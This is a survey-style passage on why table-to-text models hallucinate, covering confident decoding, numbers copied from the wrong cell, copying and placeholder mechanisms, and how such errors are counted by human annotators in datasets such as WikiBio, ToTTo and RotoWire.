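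A model can be uncertain about the next word for different reasons. If several separately trained copies of the model all spread their probability over the same words, the data probably allow more than one continuation. If each copy is confident of a different word, the copies have not learned the task well enough. Xiao and Wang compared these two kinds of uncertainty in four image captioning models, and disagreement between copies correlated more strongly with hallucination in all four. The correlations were weak, between 0.27 and 0.36, and came from captions rather than tables. Still, training texts that diverge from their tables should mainly produce the first kind of uncertainty, so the result suggests that cleaner data would not be enough to prevent hallucination.

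### The decoder's own predictions

The WikiBio table for Frank Lino gives his date and place of birth and the caption "FBI surveillance photo". Lino was a captain in the Bonanno crime family and later an informant, but neither fact is in the table. In *Sticking to the Facts*, Tian, Narayan and colleagues (2019) trained a pointer-generator, an encoder-decoder with a copying mechanism. The model described Lino as "an American criminal defense attorney".

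Divergence can explain why the model added an occupation, since most WikiBio targets contain information that their tables don't, but not why it chose "criminal defense attorney". Tian and colleagues suspect that the cause is the decoder's ability to act as a language model, continuing a sentence from the words already written. After "criminal", "defense attorney" is a fluent continuation whatever the table contains. The only related item in this table is a mention of the FBI.

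A decoder needs to generate some words that come from no table cell, such as "born" and "is an". But it can produce statements the table does not support when it generates an occupation, a name or a figure in the same way.

Pretraining strengthens the decoder's language model, and some results suggest that this may make the output less faithful to the table. In a human evaluation by Tian and colleagues, a model with a pretrained encoder and decoder was more fluent than the pointer-generator, but 75.0% of its outputs were faithful, compared with 79.6% of the pointer-generator's. They think the copying mechanism probably explains why the pointer-generator was more faithful.

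On ToTTo, Parikh and colleagues compared a model pretrained on books and Wikipedia with one pretrained on books alone. Wikipedia contains the test sentences as they were before annotators removed phrases the table did not support. On tables with unfamiliar headers, 66.6% of the outputs from the model pretrained on both were faithful, compared with 74.2% from the books-only model. On tables with familiar headers, the difference was not significant.

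### Confident decoding

Tian and colleagues designed a method called confident decoding to stop the decoder from choosing factual words without using the table. It gives each word a confidence score, which affects both training and generation.

The first component is an attention score. At each step, the decoder forms a vector v = a + h. The vector a is the output of attention and carries information from the table, while h summarises the words written so far. In an ordinary recurrent decoder, h also contains traces of the table from earlier steps. Tian and colleagues removed that connection, so everything from the table has to pass through a. They also let the attention weights add up to less than one, which allows the decoder to take very little from the table. With ‖ ‖ for the length of a vector, the attention score is

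A = ‖a‖ / ½(‖a‖ + ‖h‖ + ‖v‖)

If a and h point in the same direction and have lengths 3 and 1, v has length 4 and A is 0.75. If their lengths are 1 and 3, A is 0.25. In practice, A was about 0.6 to 0.9 for words that the table supported, and 0.2 to 0.5 for both stock words and hallucinated words.

A low attention score alone therefore can't identify a hallucination, since "is" gets one too. The second component is a separate language model that predicts the next word without access to the table. An ordinary language model would pick up facts as well as phrasing. If the only Walter in the training data were a pilot, it would learn to continue "Walter is a" with "pilot". To prevent this, Tian and colleagues weakened any earlier word with a high attention score before passing it to this model. What remains is mostly the sentence pattern. If P_B is the probability this model gives to the word,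 the confidence score is

C = A + (1 − A) P_B

The score is low only when the word owes little to the table and is also hard to predict from the sentence pattern. With invented but plausible values, it works like this:

| Word | Attention score A | Probability without the table P_B | Confidence C |
|---|---|---|---|
| "is" | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| "1938", copied from the table | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
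| "informant", not in the table | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.34 |

During training, the method uses these scores to skip parts of the target description. It keeps each word with probability C^ρ / (C^ρ + γ), where C is the word's score and ρ and γ are learned. At first ρ is 0 and γ is 1, so every word has a 50% chance of being kept. On WikiBio, ρ rose to about 3.4. If γ had stayed at 1, the method would keep "is" 44% of the time and "informant" only 2% of the time. The encoder-decoder learns from the words that remain. Another term in the objective rewards uncertainty about which words to keep, to counteract the easy solution of skipping every difficult word.

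During generation, the method multiplies each word's ordinary probability by C^κ, where C is the word's confidence score and κ is another learned number, about 0.65 on WikiBio. Suppose the decoder has written "Frank Lino is an American" and gives "criminal" a probability of 0.4 and the full stop 0.3. If their confidence scores are 0.34 and 0.65, the adjusted values are about 0.20 and 0.23, so the sentence ends. The confident version of the pointer-generator did end its sentence about Lino with "is an American". An optional step replaces any word below a confidence threshold with a placeholder and deletes the placeholders at the end.

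Human evaluators judged 500 WikiBio outputs from each system. Coverage is a measure of how much of the table the text conveys.

| System | Faithful | Coverage | Fluent | Average length in words | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator | 79.6% | 39.4% | 93.6% | 19.1 | 41.07 |
| The same with confident decoding | 86.8% | 37.8% | 94.6% | 17.0 | 38.10 |
| Transformer encoder, recurrent decoder | 75.6% | 38.4% | 95.2% | 20.1 | 42.50 |
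| The same with confident decoding, threshold 0.5 | 79.4% | 38.7% | 97.0% | 19.3 | 41.67 |
| The same with confident decoding, threshold 0.8 | 84.8% | 38.7% | 89.6% | 18.7 | 40.21 |

In the pointer-generator, confident decoding reduced the share of unfaithful outputs by about a third, from 20.4% to 13.2%. It also lowered coverage by 1.6 points and shortened the texts by about two words. The systems with placeholders lost no coverage, but the stricter threshold made them less fluent. The reported shares of unfaithful outputs are probably too low, because the evaluators accepted a claim if either the table or the human-written target supported it. A text that called Lino an informant could therefore count as faithful.

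These results do not isolate the decoder's language model as a cause, because the method also removes divergence from the training data by skipping target words that the table doesn't support. Tian and colleagues tested the components separately with PARENT, an automatic score that compares a text with both the table and the target. The full method raised PARENT precision from 77.59 to 79.52. Training on the complete targets and applying the confidence score only during generation raised it to 78.25, about a third of the full gain. Most of the improvement therefore seems to depend on the change in training.

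Another experiment tested how much the decoder depends on the table by replacing the encoded table with zeros at random steps during generation and counting how many outputs changed. More outputs changed with confident decoding than without it, so the method made the decoder depend more on the table. However, most of the changes were slight and barely affected the quality of the text.

Confident decoding does little to prevent a model from using a number from the wrong cell, because its attention score measures how much the decoder draws on the table, not which cell it draws on. In the mention-detection example, a model that copied Lee et al.'s recall of 83.7 and assigned it to the full model could still get a high confidence score. The method also relies on a recurrent decoder that keeps the table separate from the words written so far. T5 and BART mix the two in every decoder layer, so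 they would need a different attention score.

### Remembered facts in newer models

A pretrained model stores facts from its training, and these may conflict with its input. Ji and colleagues list this as a cause of hallucination, citing evidence that large pretrained models rely more on these facts than on the input. *Task Matters* (2025) suggests that the effect depends on the task. On tasks that required GPT-5.2 to rely on a supplied text, it scored about 31 points lower when the text implausibly contradicted what it had learned. Such conflicts hardly affected performance on tasks that required little knowledge.

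Describing structured data seems to be closer to the second kind of task. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) instructed nine openly available language models, not fine-tuned for the task, to put short lists of facts into sentences. Some lists contained real facts about Czech and Slovak subjects. In others, the researchers had replaced names and dates with real but incorrect ones, or with made-up ones. Kimi K3, a language model acting as judge, rated faithfulness from 1 to 5. False facts lowered the average rating by only 0.05 points and fictional ones by 0.03.

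When the input dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, despite instructions to preserve every value. The year was correct, but the sentence was unfaithful to its input. Telling the models to treat the input as authoritative made almost no difference to the average scores.

Small models added unsupported information in 3.6% of outputs when they had classified the input as factual, 7.2% when they had classified it as false, and 12.8% when they had classified it as fictional. For large models, the rate was between 0.6% and 0.7% in all three cases. The small models' classifications were close to random guesses, so the differences in their rates relate to how they classified the inputs rather than to whether the inputs were actually true.

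Larger models were more faithful, with an average score of 4.97 in English, compared with 4.70 for small ones. Mahapatra and Garain had earlier found that larger fine-tuned models often scored slightly lower on an automatic measure of faithfulness, but their largest models had 13 billion parameters. The newer result is a better guide to current large models, but it does not establish whether larger models are more faithful after fine-tuning.

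Even the small effect of false facts may come partly from the judge. Kimi K3 scored 0.35 points higher than human annotators when the facts were real but only 0.16 points higher when they were false, and that difference is larger than the effect itself. Another judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, estimated the effect at 0.18 points for the same texts but agreed less well with the human annotators.

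## How a number from the table ends up in the wrong claim

When a model describes Frank Lino as a defense attorney, it adds information that isn't in its table. An out-of-context number is harder to explain because the model may have copied it correctly but attached it to the wrong name.

Thomson and colleagues give an example from ToTTo. The table lists monthly production of the M36 tank destroyer and two variants, the M36B1 and M36B2. These are four of its rows:

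| Month | M36 | M36B1 | M36B2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1944 | 75 | 50 | (empty) |
| November 1944 | 290 | 93 | (empty) |
| December 1944 | 348 | 44 | (empty) |
| May 1945 | 10 | (empty) | 50 |

A neural system wrote that production of the M36 "increased to 50 in October, 93 in November", and 96 in December. The 50 and 93 are out of context because they are correct figures for the M36B1, not the M36. The 96 is invented, since no cell in the table contains it and the sentence describes no calculation that would produce it.

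Thomson and colleagues mark "M36" as a wrong name and 96 as a wrong number, so a count of wrong numbers would leave out the 50 and the 93.

The two kinds of error may have different sources. The Wikipedia page is titled "M36 tank destroyer", and ToTTo models usually receive the title as well as the column headers, so the input probably contained both "M36" and "M36B1". The 96 may come more from the verb "increased". Production of the M36B1 fell to 44 in December, but a larger number reads more fluently after "increased to 50 in October, 93 in November".

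### What flattening removes

When a table with C columns is flattened row by row, a value in the r-th row below the header comes r × C cells after its column header. The full tank table has four columns, and December 1944 is the eighth row, so that month's M36B1 figure, 44, comes 32 cells after the header "M36B1". The cell directly before 44 is 348, the figure for the M36.

Empty cells can add to the problem if a program skips them. The last row above then becomes `May 1945 | 10 | 50`, with the 50 in second place, where the October row has its M36B1 figure. Nothing in the string would show that this 50 belongs to the M36B2. *LLM/Agent-as-Data-Analyst* (2025), a survey of language models in data analysis, describes the loss of structure as a general drawback of flattening.

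Some networks designed for tables keep this information. According to *DeepTable* (2026), a model called TAPAS adds a code for the row and column to each token, and TableFormer adjusts the attention between two tokens according to how their cells are related. *TabuLM* (2026) gives a formula for such an adjustment. Before the softmax, each attention score receives a bonus

b = β_R [same row] + β_C [same column] + β_H [either token is in the header row]

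where each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and the network learns the three weights separately for each attention head. Suppose all three weights are 1. The bonus between 44 and its own header, "M36B1", is then 2, because the two share a column and one of them is a header. The bonus between 44 and "M36" is only 1. Other things being equal, the correct header receives e, or about 2.7, times as much attention as the wrong one.

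T5's position bias, which adjusts the attention score between two tokens, depends only on the distance between them, whether or not they share a column. T5 therefore has to learn from the training pairs how to match values to headers, which it can do, for example, by using the separators between cells.

### Four similar scores

Distance from the header cannot be the whole explanation, because models also misplace values that stand right next to their labels. Ampomah, Burton and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Textual Explanations for Machine Learning Models Performance*, fine-tuned T5 and BART to describe how well a classifier performs. A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes, and each table lists its scores on a few measures. Slightly simplified, one input reads:

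`auc | high | 95.87% && precision | high | 89.13% && accuracy | high | 90.73% && sensitivity | high | 90.32%`

Sensitivity is another name for recall, and AUC measures how well the classifier ranks cases. Only a rating, which human experts supplied, stands between each name and its value. The smallest version of T5 nevertheless listed the four measures, then the four scores, and put three of the scores in the wrong order:

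| Measure | Score in the table | Score in T5-small's text |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 89.13 | 89.13 |
| AUC | 95.87 | 90.32 |
| Accuracy | 90.73 | 95.87 |
| Sensitivity | 90.32 | 90.73 |

All four numbers in the summary appear in the table, but three are used out of context. All four are percentages rated "high" and lie within seven points of each other, so the wrong version sounds as natural as the right one. Ampomah and colleagues call the summary "mostly valid", which seems too favorable.

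Unsupported training texts are an unlikely cause of this error, because the researchers checked all 1,010 expert-written descriptions and kept only the 825 that accurately captured the table. The sentence pattern may have contributed, since a list of names followed by a list of values requires the decoder to keep two lists in the same order. But BART-large used the same pattern for this table and matched every score correctly.

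Other models made different mistakes. T5-base used the precision score to make an incorrect claim about false positives. T5-large reported the precision correctly as 89.13% but called it "very low". BART-large described the dataset as perfectly balanced, although its classes were split 62% to 38%. Of the five unmodified models, only BART-base described the table correctly.

Ampomah and colleagues attribute the errors to linearisation. Their best evidence is that changing the order of the measures in the input string, while keeping the scores the same, changed the description and sometimes introduced false statements. To counter this, they added copies of the training tables with the measures in different orders, which increased the training set from 725 pairs to 4,529.

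They also designed a component called the Metrics Processing Unit. It encodes the names, ratings and values separately, then adds the encodings together position by position, so that the same vector carries information about "AUC" and about 95.87. The encoder receives these vectors along with the flattened table. With this unit, T5-small gave all four scores correctly in one example, but the researchers did not count errors across the test set. Their results therefore show that fine-tuned T5 can misplace scores, but not how often it does so or how many of these errors the unit prevents.

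### Copying a value without its row or column

One might expect an explicit copying mechanism to solve the problem. Shimorina and Gardent (2018), in *Handling Rare Items in Data-to-Text Generation*, tested the mechanism of the pointer-generator, which gives each word w the probability

p(w) = p_gen P_vocab(w) + (1 − p_gen) Σ aᵢ, summed over every input position i that holds w

P_vocab is the ordinary distribution over the vocabulary, and aᵢ is the attention on position i. At each step the network calculates p_gen, a number between 0 and 1 that sets the balance between generating a word and copying one. If p_gen is close to 0, almost all the probability goes to words in the input.

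The sum is over positions that hold the same word, whatever row and column they come from. Suppose the decoder has written "In October 1944, production of the M36 reached". The correct continuation is 75. Let p_gen be 0.2, let P_vocab be 0.01 for both 75 and 50, and let the attention be as follows:

| Cell | Attention |
|---|---|
| 75 (M36, October 1944) | 0.35 |
| 50 (M36B1, October 1944) | 0.30 |
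| 50 (M36B2, May 1945) | 0.25 |
| All other cells | 0.10 |

Then p(75) = 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.35 = 0.282, while p(50) = 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8 × (0.30 + 0.25) = 0.442. The correct cell has the most attention, but the decoder writes 50 because two wrong cells both contain that number. The output doesn't record either cell.

Training does not directly correct attention to the wrong cell. The objective raises p(w) for each word w in the target description, and extra attention on any cell that holds w raises p(w) by the same amount. If a writer mentions one Orlando Magic player's five rebounds, attention to a teammate's five steals reduces the loss just as much. The model can learn the right column only from examples in which the competing cells hold different numbers.

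Copying helps with some errors. Shimorina and Gardent trained recurrent networks on the E2E restaurant data, and an annotator checked 40 outputs from each system. Copying reduced the share of wrong values from 16.13% to zero. But when the test set used restaurant names that the model had never seen in training, the copying model again got 16.13% wrong. Replacing restaurant names and nearby landmarks with placeholders eliminated wrong values in both settings. These tests are weak evidence about tables with many rows, because each E2E input describes a single restaurant and so contains few similar values to confuse.

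T5 and BART have no p_gen and no separate copying step. Attention in each decoder layer brings information from the encoder's vectors into the decoder's own vector d. After the last layer, the network multiplies d by a matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and applies softmax:

p(w) = softmax(W d)_w

The model can copy 83.7 only if attention brings in enough information from that cell to make the number's tokens the most probable. The cell's vector may also contain its row and column, but the model can reproduce the digits without using that information. The model also chooses each token separately, so if T5 began a number with attention on 82.2 and finished it with attention on 83.7, it could write 82.7, which is in neither cell.

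The "Dwyane Dragic" sentence, from an earlier neural system, looks like a mixture of this kind on a larger scale. Thomson and colleagues print the statistics of the two players it might describe:

| | Points | Field goals | Three-pointers | Free throws | Rebounds | Assists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goran Dragić | 22 | 8 of 16 | 3 of 7 | 3 of 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Lou Williams | 29 | 9 of 18 | 4 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 1 | 2 |
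| "Dwyane Dragic" | 22 | 9 of 17 | 3 of 7 | 3 of 3 | 6 | 5 |

Most of the figures are Dragić's. The 9 matches Williams, although a number that small could come from almost anywhere, and the 17 and 6 match neither player. The resulting line is impossible, because nine field goals, three of them three-pointers, and three free throws make 24 points, not 22. Thomson and colleagues doubt that inspecting the system's attention would reveal whom the sentence is about. They expect it would at best show the model shifting between the two players' records.

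People make similar mistakes. Thomson and colleagues found that some human-written basketball summaries contained numbers the writer had apparently copied from an adjacent row or column. Models are trained to produce such summaries, so their training data includes a few misplaced numbers.

### Comparisons

To write a sentence such as "our full model has higher recall", the model has to find 82.2 and 83.7 in the table, determine which is larger, and connect "higher" to the right name. For numericNLG, Suadaa and colleagues tried to remove the comparison step by adding precalculated results to two of their four inputs. The mention-detection table yields nine such results: for each measure, the largest value, the smallest value and the difference between the models.

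T5 generated the same false claim from all four inputs. With the plain lists and with the sentences listing the full model's scores, the claim was that the full model was better on recall and F1 (in one case in the garbled phrase "recall f1 score"). With the calculated results alone, the metrics were precision and recall. With the scores and the results together, they were again recall and F1.

The first two inputs lacked Lee et al.'s scores, so T5 could only guess. The last two already contained the answer, so arithmetic can't have been the obstacle. Suadaa and colleagues suggest that T5 had difficulty aligning longer inputs with its output. The training texts may also have contributed. Papers usually present a new model because it beats earlier ones, so "outperforms" is likely to follow "our full model", and a measure has to come next.

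### Filling placeholders from one row

Suadaa and colleagues' second remedy was a copying mechanism based on placeholders. During training, a program searches each description for names and numbers that match the calculated results or, failing that, the original table, and replaces them with labels such as MAX-HEADER (the model with the highest score), MAX-METRIC (the measure) and MAX-VALUE (the score itself). T5 learns to write sentences that contain these labels, and a separate algorithm fills them in afterward.

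The algorithm tries to take everything in a sentence from the same row of results, which Suadaa and colleagues call a content set. Suppose T5 writes "MAX-HEADER achieves higher MAX-METRIC and MAX-METRIC":

1. The first row of maximum results is (our full model, precision, 89.6), so MAX-HEADER becomes "our full model". The algorithm stores "precision" and 89.6 as the preferred candidates for the rest of the sentence.
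2. The first MAX-METRIC becomes "precision", from the stored candidates.
3. The second MAX-METRIC needs another measure, so the algorithm moves to the next row, (our full model, F1, 85.7), and fills in "F1".

The resulting sentence, "our full model achieves higher precision and F1", is true. If it had included 83.7, the number could only have appeared with its own model and measure, as long as the sentence stayed within one content set. The pointer-generator formula has no such link between a number and its model and measure.

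The link is weaker when a sentence uses several rows. The algorithm prioritizes a single content set but does not require one. In the example, both rows happen to have the same model in first place, but the third maximum result is (Lee et al., recall, 83.7). If T5 had generated a third MAX-METRIC, the same steps would have produced "our full model achieves higher precision, F1 and recall".

T5 also still generates the words around the placeholders. For one type of input, the placeholder version generated a claim that the full model beat the state of the art "by a large margin", then gave the margin as 0.8%. The 0.8% is the difference in F1, but no measure is named in the sentence.

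### What the human raters counted

To test the effect on accuracy, Suadaa and colleagues had three graduate students rate the descriptions of 30 tables chosen at random from the test set. For each description, the students counted how many facts the table supported and how many it contradicted. They counted descriptive facts, which repeat a number from the table, separately from inferred facts, such as comparisons.

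The paper reports percentages and averages per rating. Each system has 90 ratings, so multiplying the averages by 90 and matching the results to the percentages gives the underlying counts. For example, fine-tuned T5 averaged 0.07 contradicted and 0.05 supported descriptive facts per rating, and only 6 contradicted facts out of 11 fits both those averages and the reported 54.55%.

| System | Contradicted descriptive facts | Contradicted inferred facts |
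|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates | 1 of 91 (1%) | 10 of 94 (11%) |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2 | 115 of 118 (97%) | 175 of 214 (82%) |
| Fine-tuned T5 | 6 of 11 (55%) | 99 of 144 (69%) |
| Fine-tuned T5 with placeholders | 4 of 8 (50%) | 52 of 122 (43%) |

A fifth system, a pointer-generator, produced mostly repeated phrases, and the raters found no facts in its output. GPT-2, a decoder-only language model, often wrote numbers that were not in the table.

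The percentages for T5's descriptive facts mean very little because they rest on eleven judgments. Three people read the same texts, so those judgments may concern only four or five different statements. The inferred facts are better evidence. With placeholders, the share of inferred facts that were contradicted fell from 68.75% to 42.62%. The average number of supported inferred facts rose from 0.50 to 0.78 per description, so the improvement did not come from making fewer claims that could be confirmed.

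The placeholders may not explain all of the improvement, though. For the human study, Suadaa and colleagues gave each system the input with which it had scored best on most automatic measures. Plain T5 received only the scores of the model under discussion, while T5 with placeholders received the fullest input, which included the calculated comparisons. The two systems therefore differed in the information they received as well as in their copying mechanism, and plain T5's input often didn't show which model in the table was better.

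The raters counted 155 facts in T5's output on this dataset, of which 144 were inferred. Most of its false statements were therefore wrong comparisons rather than wrong copies of a number. Suadaa and colleagues did not record how many of the false descriptive facts used a number from another cell.

### Looking up one value and describing a group

In *Natural Language Explanations for Machine Learning Classification Decisions*, Burton, Al Moubayed and Enshaei tested looking up values separately from writing about them. Their models explain why a classifier made a particular decision. In one example, a classifier rates a wine as high quality, and a table shows how much each feature, such as acidity or alcohol, supported that rating (positive values) or opposed it (negative values). The researchers fine-tuned T5 and BART on tables paired with explanations written by experts, after discarding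 inaccurate explanations.

The evaluation compared the output of eight versions of BART on 30 test records. The versions differed in model size, number of input features and amount of training data. A sentence counted as wrong if it contained an error or made no sense.

| What the sentence describes | Share of wrong sentences, lowest to highest of the eight versions |
|---|---|
| The predicted class and its probability | 6–15% |
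| The most influential features | 3–22% |
| A group such as the positive or negative features | 33–62% |
| "Among these" or "all the remaining features" | 49–91% |
| The decision as a whole | 14–46% |
| All sentences | 25–42% |

Burton and colleagues had no category for values in the wrong context, so these rates don't measure how often numbers were used out of context. They do show that BART made few errors when it reported a probability or named the top features, and many when it made a claim about a group of features. One explanation of a prediction that an employee would leave a company listed "all the remaining features such as MaritalStatus, Department, or Age" as counting against the prediction. The three named features did count against it, but the word "all" makes the claim false because others, including education, counted in its favor.

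In a separate experiment, Burton and colleagues trained the models to answer questions about the same kind of input. The input lists feature names and values separately, so a model has to match positions in two lists of up to 20 items to find a feature's value. They trained the models on 27,000 synthetic examples and tested them on 469 real ones.

| Question | BART | T5 |
|---|---|---|
| What is the probability of this class? | 94% | 100% |
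| What is the value of this feature? | 87% | 99% |
| Which of the top features are positive? | 59% | 85% |
| Which of the top features are negative? | 76% | 97% |
| Which features in this list support the prediction? | 62% | 90% |
| Which features in this list oppose it? | 82% | 92% |
| Which features exceed this absolute value? | 73% | 87% |
| Which features are least important? | 39% | 73% |
| All questions | 73% | 91% |

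T5 scored 99% on the second question, which shows that a fine-tuned encoder-decoder can match a value to its label even when the two are far apart in the string. The flattened input evidently contains enough information for this. Generating text is harder than answering a question, however, because no question specifies which feature to look up. The model has to choose a feature, keep track of it while generating the sentence, and retrieve the matching value at the right point.

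The comparison is imperfect because the question-answering models had 27,000 training examples, while the writing models had 328 pairs, or 3,280 with relabelled copies, so part of the difference may come from the amount of training. The list questions also required an exact match. BART once answered "F5, F8, C1" instead of "F5, F8, F1", giving a class label in place of a feature label, and the whole answer counted as wrong even though the other two items were right. BART also gave one feature's value as 0.02 instead of 0.01, and the answer alone does not show whether it copied another feature's value or made the number up.

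### How models link a value to its row and column

In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) looked inside language models for the mechanism that links a value to its labels. They studied texts that state several facts about several people or objects, such as where each person was born and now lives. These facts have the same form as records in a table.

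In Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B, researchers found that the vector for each value contains something like a grid reference. One coordinate gives the person's position in the order of introduction, and the other gives the fact type's position. To check that the models use these coordinates, the researchers altered them. Shifting the fact-type coordinate made the original answer less likely and raised the score of the answer at the new position. Similar changes in random directions had little effect.

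A misplaced number could then result from a wrong coordinate. Dai and colleagues also found that types of facts with similar meanings, such as "works as" and "serves as", had similar coordinates. If the same holds for tables, a model would confuse the precision column with recall more easily than with year of publication. They did not test this, and they used synthetic prose.

Position seems to become a less reliable cue for finding an item as the number of items grows. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) gave nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families lists of up to 20 facts like "Ann loves pie". Just before the model answered, they replaced its internal vector with one that came from a different text and pointed to another place in the list. When that place was near the beginning or end, the model usually answered with the item there. In the middle, the positional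 signal determined only about 20% of the answers, and many of the others were nearby items. A data-to-text model with the same weakness would tend to take numbers from neighboring rows. However, the models gave these answers after their vectors were replaced, and in normal operation they also used the words themselves to find the right item.

*A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) used actual tables, although the tasks were question answering and fact checking. Early layers spread their attention over the whole table, and middle layers concentrated it on the cells relevant to the question. For 200 questions that required looking up a cell, the researchers recorded the 20 cells that received the most attention in the middle layers. The correct cell was not among these 20 in 52.8% of a Llama model's wrong answers and 74.4% of a Qwen model's.

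In almost half of Llama's wrong answers, the correct cell was among the 20. When the middle layers attended to the correct cell, the models answered only 65.6% and 71.2% of the questions correctly. Attention to the right cell therefore does not guarantee a right answer, which fits the view that a decoder can draw on several cells at once and reproduce the wrong one.

None of these three studies tested T5 or BART. They used decoder-only models, in which each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the vector for a row name cannot contain information from the values that follow it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues explain one of the retrieval mechanisms they found as a way around this restriction. In the encoders of T5 and BART, every token can attend to every other, so the vectors for a row name and its values can each contain information from the other. These models may therefore link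 row names to values differently, and make different mistakes when the link fails.

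## Counting errors by hand

A model that links one number to the wrong row may produce a text with a single wrong figure among many correct ones. Whether this gives an error rate of 5% or 100% depends on what annotators count. Here is a constructed description of the mention-detection table:

> Our full model reaches a precision of 89.6 and a recall of 83.7. Its F1 of 85.7 is 0.8 points higher than that of Lee et al. Training took 12 hours.

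The text states five facts, and the table supports three of them. The recall of 83.7 belongs to Lee et al., so that number is used out of context. The table has no training times, so the 12 is invented.

| Unit | With an error | Total | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words (only "83.7" and "12" marked) | 2 | 31 | 6% |
| Facts | 2 | 5 | 40% |
| Sentences | 2 | 3 | 67% |
| Texts | 1 | 1 | 100% |

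Correct but unnecessary sentences can lower some of these rates. If the model had also listed all three of Lee et al.'s scores correctly, two of eight facts would be wrong and the rate per fact would fall to 25%, even though the text would contain the same two errors.

The choice of error label affects the measured rate as much as the choice of unit. Counting only out-of-context numbers gives a rate of 20% per fact, and so does counting only invented ones. Someone judging real-world accuracy would not count the 12 hours as an error if training took that long.

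### Annotating a basketball summary

In *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, Thomson and Reiter (2020) describe the most thorough method for counting such errors by hand. They tried it on 21 generated basketball summaries and found 418 errors, 184 of them wrong numbers. Thomson and colleagues later analysed 90 summaries annotated in the same way.

The annotators came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. To qualify, they had to find at least 70% of the known errors in a test summary. In the first study, 18 people attempted the test, four passed, and three of those took on the work. They highlighted each error, assigned it to one of the six categories (name, number, word, context, not checkable or other) and supplied a correction where possible.

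Each annotator took 20 to 30 minutes to check a summary of about 300 words. Three annotators at US$8 each, plus Amazon's 20% fee, cost US$28.80 per summary, and a researcher spent another half hour on each one. Thomson and Reiter also tried five annotators, but this raised the cost without changing the results much.

A curator then merges the three sets of annotations, keeping the errors that at least two people found. If one annotator marks a player's name and another marks the player's points and rebounds, the rule is to choose the fewest corrections, so the curator records one wrong name and does not count the misplaced numbers.

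This probably hides few sentences about players. Thomson and Reiter (2021), in *Generation Challenges*, broke down the errors in 60 of the 90 summaries and found 474 wrong numbers but only 21 wrong player names. They also found 162 wrong team names, but many came from guesses about a team's next game, which was not in the systems' data.

The curated list for all 90 summaries contained 1,836 errors. All three annotators had marked 1,040 of them identically, so Thomson and colleagues accepted those without another check. Four people reviewed the other 796. All four confirmed 702 of these, and three confirmed another 57. The researchers excluded the remaining 37 doubtful cases from the final counts.

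Three of the four reviewers were the original annotators, so the review is better evidence that they were consistent than that they were right, even though they did not see their earlier answers.

Individual annotators found between 82% and 87% of the verified errors, and any two together found at least 96%. Between 92% and 98% of the errors each person reported were valid. The figures for errors found are somewhat too high, since an error that all three annotators missed would not have been counted. In a fairer test, Thomson and colleagues inserted 355 simple errors into human-written summaries, and at least two annotators found 94% of them.

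### Machine errors and human errors

The 90 summaries came from three neural systems, none of which used T5 or BART. Wiseman and colleagues (2017) used a copying mechanism, Puduppully and colleagues (2019) built a system that plans the content before writing, and Rebuffel and colleagues (2020) used an encoder that groups statistics by player and team. For comparison, annotators checked 40 human-written summaries from RotoWire by nearly the same method. The table gives the average number of errors per summary, excluding the planted ones.

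| Error | Wiseman et al. | Puduppully et al. | Rebuffel et al. | Human writers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 10.33 | 7.50 | 4.67 | 0.93 |
| Name | 6.50 | 5.67 | 5.53 | 0.25 |
| Word | 6.30 | 4.37 | 4.63 | 0.28 |
| Context | 0.17 | 0.33 | 1.13 | 0.10 |
| Other | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Not checkable | 1.03 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 3.25 |
| All | 24.33 | 18.80 | 16.83 | 4.83 |
| All except not checkable | 23.30 | 17.87 | 16.00 | 1.58 |

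Rebuffel and colleagues' system made fewer than half as many number errors as Wiseman and colleagues' system. This fits the idea that a model is less likely to misplace a number if its encoder keeps each player's statistics together, although the systems also differed in other ways. However, Rebuffel and colleagues' system made more context errors. Nearly all of these involved players, and often the text implied that a player was on the wrong team. Thomson and Reiter suggest that its encoder may be better at grouping a player's statistics but worse at ordering the players.

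The figure of 4.67 for number errors includes invented and miscalculated numbers as well as numbers used out of context. Some errors arise when a system copies a figure incorrectly, which can produce a number that is nowhere in the table. Others arise when it miscalculates a figure, such as a halftime score that it has to add up from the quarters. Thomson and Reiter found both kinds to be common but did not count them separately.

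Thomson and colleagues planted mistakes in the human-written summaries because they expected annotators to find few others. To their surprise, the annotators found 63 errors in the 40 texts that had not been planted, and more than half were wrong numbers. One writer reversed two digits and gave a player 43 minutes on the court instead of 34. A few of the 63 were closer to differences of opinion, such as whether it was too early in the season to call the Indiana Pacers "desperate".

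Rebuffel and colleagues' system made about ten times as many errors as the human writers, and five times as many number errors. Counting uncheckable statements as errors would reduce the overall ratio to three and a half. Human writers made more such statements, probably because they could draw on what they had seen and on their knowledge of past seasons. Treating them as errors would be misleading when comparing people with systems that had only the statistics.

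### The same method on single sentences

In *Error Analysis of ToTTo Table-to-Text Neural NLG Models*, Sundararajan, Sripada and Reiter (2022) adapted this method to four T5 models fine-tuned on ToTTo. They annotated 754 sentences about politics from each model. One table covers the Bulgarian election of 1901, in which the Progressive Liberal Party received 58,860 votes and 40 of the 164 seats. A T5 model with 220 million parameters wrote that the party won "58,860 of the 164 seats", using a number from the correct row but the wrong column.

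| Model | Sentences with an error | Individual errors | Number errors | Sentences with only an omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-small | 138 (18%) | 162 | 7 | 218 (29%) |
| T5-base, trained by Sundararajan et al. | 118 (16%) | 139 | 10 | 244 (32%) |
| T5-base, from a public benchmark | 103 (14%) | 124 | 12 | 240 (32%) |
| T5-large, from the same benchmark | 98 (13%) | 103 | 10 | 232 (31%) |

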